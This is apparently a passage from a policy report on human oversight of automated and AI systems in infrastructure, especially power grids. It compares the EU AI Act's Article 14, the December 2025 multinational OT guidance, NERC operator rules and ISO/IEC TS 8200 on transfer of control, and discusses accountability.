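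Demoting an automated system works only if someone or something else can do its job. A reviewer who handles 12 requests an hour can't approve every action of software that performs 100 an hour. The company would have to call in more reviewers, reduce the number of actions, or switch to simpler automation, as Google's cooling system does. Leyli-abadi and colleagues require software with full control to fall back to a lower level of automation after a fault, so that people can intervene in detail. Those people need recent practice, which they may not have if the software has been acting alone.

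Once engineers fix the fault, the software is a new version, and its old record is evidence only about the parts they left unchanged. Operators may also distrust it for longer than its reliability warrants. If the company has written down the conditions for restoring authority before any failure, it can base the decision on those conditions rather than on the operators' alarm or the managers' impatience. Regular drills, in which the control room works for a few hours with the software's authority reduced by one step, can show whether the company still has enough people and skill to manage a real reduction.

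## What law and official guidance require of human oversight

The law usually allows a company's software to act alone. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee certain AI systems, but not that they approve each action, and this duty doesn't yet apply to infrastructure. American power grid rules regulate control-room operators more than the software they use.

### Which systems the EU counts as high-risk

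The AI Act's main duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. In infrastructure, these are AI systems intended as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act places these duties on the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) changed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software used only for convenience or to optimize performance does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

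The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret the category narrowly. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the software must directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, and the deployer must be a company that its government has designated as a "critical entity" under a separate EU law. The same software could therefore be high-risk at one company and not at another.

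| Infrastructure | High-risk in the draft | Not high-risk in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Digital | Controlling fire alarms in a cloud-computing center | Managing trouble tickets, optimizing a network, predicting its load |
| Electricity | Detecting anomalies in order to monitor grid stability or shutdown procedures | Forecasting demand, monitoring for cyberattacks |
| Gas and water | Sensing pressure in a water system | Predicting pipeline maintenance while separate safety systems keep working |
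| Road traffic | Adjusting traffic lights to the traffic | Analyzing traffic flow without changing the signals |

On this reading, most telecom automation falls outside the high-risk class, probably including diagnostic tools such as Alibaba's BiAn. Systems whose failure could cut off emergency calls, as the Optus outage did, may be an exception, because the amended law covers software whose failure would endanger health and safety. The Commission published its draft in May 2026, two months before the amendment became law.

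The boundary between high-risk and other software is also unclear for power grids. The European Commission's draft gives the example of software that warns the control room of a likely outage so that an operator can switch loads. The draft doesn't treat this software as high-risk, because the warning is only one precaution among several and the software doesn't act by itself. But it does treat software as high-risk if it detects anomalies to support decisions about grid stability. A company could have trouble deciding which description fits its own tool.

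The guidelines won't be binding, but Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, expects regulators to use them as a starting point. The company reports that the Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026.

### When the duties begin

The duties for high-risk infrastructure systems will apply from December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, and the amending regulation entered into force on July 27, 2026. For AI systems that are high-risk because they belong to products covered by other EU safety laws, the duties will apply from August 2, 2028. The EU said it delayed the duties partly because technical standards were late and national authorities were slow to prepare.

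Systems already in use before the new date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterward, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case.

This exemption is awkward to apply when a company widens a system's authority in steps. Suppose a private grid company installs software in 2027 that only gives advice, then lets it switch equipment by itself in 2029. The code might hardly change, but the software could do far more harm. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the test as whether the company has "substantially modified" the system. That doesn't settle whether new permissions count, so a cautious company would assume they do.

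### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while the systems are in use. The oversight has to be in proportion to the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context of its use. According to the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people in charge must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

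- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Nothing in this list requires a person to approve an action beforehand. The Article requires that only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm the identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. The legislators evidently chose not to require such approval for infrastructure.

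A human-on-the-loop arrangement can therefore comply. So can some systems that act too fast for anyone to intervene in a single action, provided people can oversee and stop the system as a whole. Sharma and Pursiainen likewise conclude that the Act doesn't prohibit fully automated operation. They add that oversight can include built-in constraints that the system can't override, similar to operating limits.

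The Article's flexibility also makes it hard to apply. The Article sets no maximum time for an override and no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch. A stop button would be little use on software that can do all its damage in two seconds. Stopping may also be dangerous, for example halfway through a series of switching operations, so the provider has to work out what a "safe state" means for the whole grid.

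### The December 2025 guidance

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) gives more specific advice for operational technology, meaning computer systems that monitor or control physical equipment such as pumps and circuit breakers. Nine cybersecurity and law-enforcement agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued the document, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

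The agencies are more cautious than the AI Act about letting software act alone. They advise companies to limit AI's active control of equipment "without a human in the loop", citing safety concerns and that AI may respond too slowly for some equipment. They also conclude that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

But the agencies use "human in the loop" to cover more than approval of every action. For software that only makes recommendations, they suggest sending its proposals through the company's existing process for approving changes. For software that updates control logic, they suggest using safety thresholds, independent sensors or changes of state to create points where a person can intervene. They warn that software in direct control can let a problem escalate before operators notice. They also mention, without objecting,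 that some local controllers already run small trained models for tasks such as balancing load.

Much of the guidance concerns AI failures. The agencies recommend that companies set performance thresholds below which the system returns to conventional automation or manual control. Emergency plans should include ways to bypass or replace the AI, and companies should negotiate contracts that let them switch off AI features in equipment they buy. Because people who rely on AI can lose the skill to work without it, the agencies also recommend training operators to check its output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses.

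The agencies write, "Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety." They don't specify which humans, but they advise companies to define the roles of developers, suppliers and users in advance, to avoid confusion over liability after an accident.

The document states that it imposes no requirements, doesn't override existing law, and leaves companies free to ignore its advice. A regulator or court might still treat it as evidence of good practice, but a company doesn't break the law simply by departing from it.

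### Certified operators on the North American grid

NERC's reliability standards are binding in the United States, and serious violations can lead to fines of more than $1 million a day. Standard PER-003-2, which took effect in 2019, requires companies that run the high-voltage grid to staff their real-time control positions with NERC-certified operators. Operators earn the certificate by passing an exam and keep it through continuing training.

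Someone without a certificate may do reliability work only under the direct supervision of a certified operator at the same position, who is ultimately responsible for it. This rule was written for trainees. The standard covers personnel and doesn't mention AI, nor does it limit how much of the work software may do while a certified operator is at the desk. It would be natural, though, to treat software like a trainee, with the certified operator responsible for what it does.

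NERC's cybersecurity standards also affect AI indirectly, because they apply to equipment whose failure or misuse could harm the grid within 15 minutes. An AI tool that switches lines would probably meet that definition, so the company would have to control access to it and manage changes to its software. A tool that plans next week's maintenance might not. These rules protect an AI tool from tampering and careless changes, but they don't cover the quality of its decisions.

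A grid company can therefore comply with the staffing rule and still have an operator who can't follow what the software is doing. The certificate is evidence that the operator understands the grid, which is necessary for judging the software's actions but may not be enough.

### Controllability and transfer of control

ISO/IEC TS 8200, a technical specification published in 2024 by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, addresses part of that gap. It covers the controllability of automated AI systems. ISO calls an AI system controllable if a human or another external agent can intervene in its functioning. Transfer of control means changing who or what controls the system, for example from the software to an operator.

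Sharma and Pursiainen identify four main concerns in the specification: whether people can observe the system's state, how control passes between parties, how the system reacts to uncertainty, and how developers verify that all this works.

Suppose software rerouting power around an overloaded line reaches a condition it can't handle and has to hand control to an operator. The operator needs to see which switches the software has already moved. The exact moment control passes must be clear, or both the operator and the software may issue commands, or neither may. Something also has to keep the grid stable during the transfer. If the operator needs one minute to notice the request and two more to understand the situation, the transfer takes at least three minutes. That is workable if the line can stay overloaded for 20 minutes, but not if it will fail in two.

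The "other external agent" can be a machine. Control could pass to a simple conventional controller in well under a second, and the operator could take over from that controller later. So a system can be controllable even when no person could respond in time. A related ISO and IEC report, TR 5469, covers the use of non-AI safety functions for AI-controlled equipment.

Like most standards, TS 8200 is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it compulsory. It is most useful for deciding what to ask a supplier: how long a transfer of control takes, what the software does while it waits, and who has tested this under realistic conditions.

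### Two actions under these rules

Two cases show what the rules would mean in practice. In the first, the grid's frequency drops and software disconnects some customers within 150 milliseconds. In the second, software plans to reroute power tomorrow so that a crew can repair a line.

| Rule | Disconnecting customers within 150 ms | Rerouting power tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14, if the system is high-risk | Supervision of the system as a whole, with a way to stop it | Approval, or a veto with enough time to use it |
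| December 2025 guidance | Preferably conventional automation; AI only with thresholds and a fallback | Approval through the normal process for changes |
| NERC standards | Automatic action, with certified operators in the control room | Switching under a certified operator's responsibility |
| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Transfer to another machine | Transfer to an operator before or during the switching |

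When automatic load shedding disconnects customers from the grid, nobody can approve or veto the first action. People need about a fifth of a second to react even to a simple signal they are expecting, so the customers would be disconnected before an operator could press a button. NERC's standards require grid companies to have automatic load shedding. The AI Act doesn't cover the conventional equipment for it, because the Act excludes software that only follows rules written by people.

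Article 14 would matter if a company replaced that equipment with a trained model. People could then oversee the model by deciding when it may act and which customers it may disconnect, monitoring its condition, and switching back to the conventional equipment if its performance declined. They would do all of this before or after the 150 milliseconds. Under the December 2025 guidance, the company should first ask whether it needs AI for this job, since an established technology already does it.

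The second action leaves hours for a person to check it, so approval can satisfy all four rules. A veto would probably satisfy Article 14 too, but it fits less well with the agencies' preference for people in the loop. Leyli-abadi and colleagues propose a further check, in which a regulatory officer compares decisions with standards for trustworthy AI. This check is feasible for tomorrow's plan, but it would add delay in an emergency.

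But Article 14 may not apply to the second action. If the software only recommends plans, as TenneT's GridOptions does, the draft guidelines suggest that it may not be a safety component. The company would then have no duty under the Article to make its operators aware of automation bias, even though the Article is especially concerned with that bias in systems that give recommendations. The draft relies on the operator's check of the advice as a real safeguard, which research on automation bias gives reasons to doubt.

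### Accountability or a convenient person to blame

Supporters of mandatory human checks argue that a person has to answer for decisions that can black out a city. An operator can be questioned, retrained or dismissed, and can refuse an order that seems dangerous. Without a required human role, a company could blame every failure on its software, and the supplier could reply that the company had misused it. A legal duty also gives companies a reason to keep enough skilled staff when automation would let them cut costs.

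In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and found two problems. People generally can't perform the oversight that the policies expect of them. The promise of human oversight also makes flawed algorithms seem acceptable and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for them.

Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then have a say before the agency adopts the algorithm. This would shift the burden from the individual overseer to the institution.

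In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish describes how that overseer can take the blame when an automated system they have limited control over fails, which protects the system and the company behind it. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Many accounts stressed the operators' mistakes, although an indicator light had led them to believe that an open valve was closed.

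A later case shows why blame can be hard to divide. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors didn't charge Uber. But people are known to be bad at monitoring automated systems, and US accident investigators also criticized the company for doing too little about drivers' complacency.

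Article 14 partly answers these objections by requiring the provider to make effective oversight possible, so an overseer who lacked the time or information to intervene could point to a defect in the design. But IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* points out that after an accident, investigators will also consider how closely the overseer followed the provider's instructions. An overseer told to "monitor all actions" of software that takes hundreds an hour will have broken those instructions before any accident happens.

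Green's critique applies less directly to infrastructure than to the decisions he studied, such as who receives a public benefit. His demand for evidence that oversight works is easier to meet in a control room, because whether a switching plan overloads a line is a matter of fact, and a company can test its operators on simulated plans that contain mistakes. Such evidence is still needed there, since reviewers in the approval studies often let bad actions through, and operators often miss failures of automation that usually works.

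A mandatory check makes sense for tomorrow's rerouting if operators have enough time, can see the likely effects, may refuse without penalty, and catch a useful share of planted errors. If any of these is missing, the company should fix it or stop presenting the check as a safeguard. For the 150-millisecond action, holding the operator on shift responsible for each disconnection would make them the scapegoat Elish describes. Responsibility belongs with the people who chose the software, set its limits and decided it was ready.

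Good records make it easier to assign blame fairly after an accident. The December 2025 guidance recommends logging an AI system's actions under an identity separate from any human user's. Investigators can then tell whether an operator issued a command, approved it or was only on duty when the software acted. If the log also records what the operator's screen showed and how long the operator had to respond, they may also be able to tell whether anyone could have prevented the accident.
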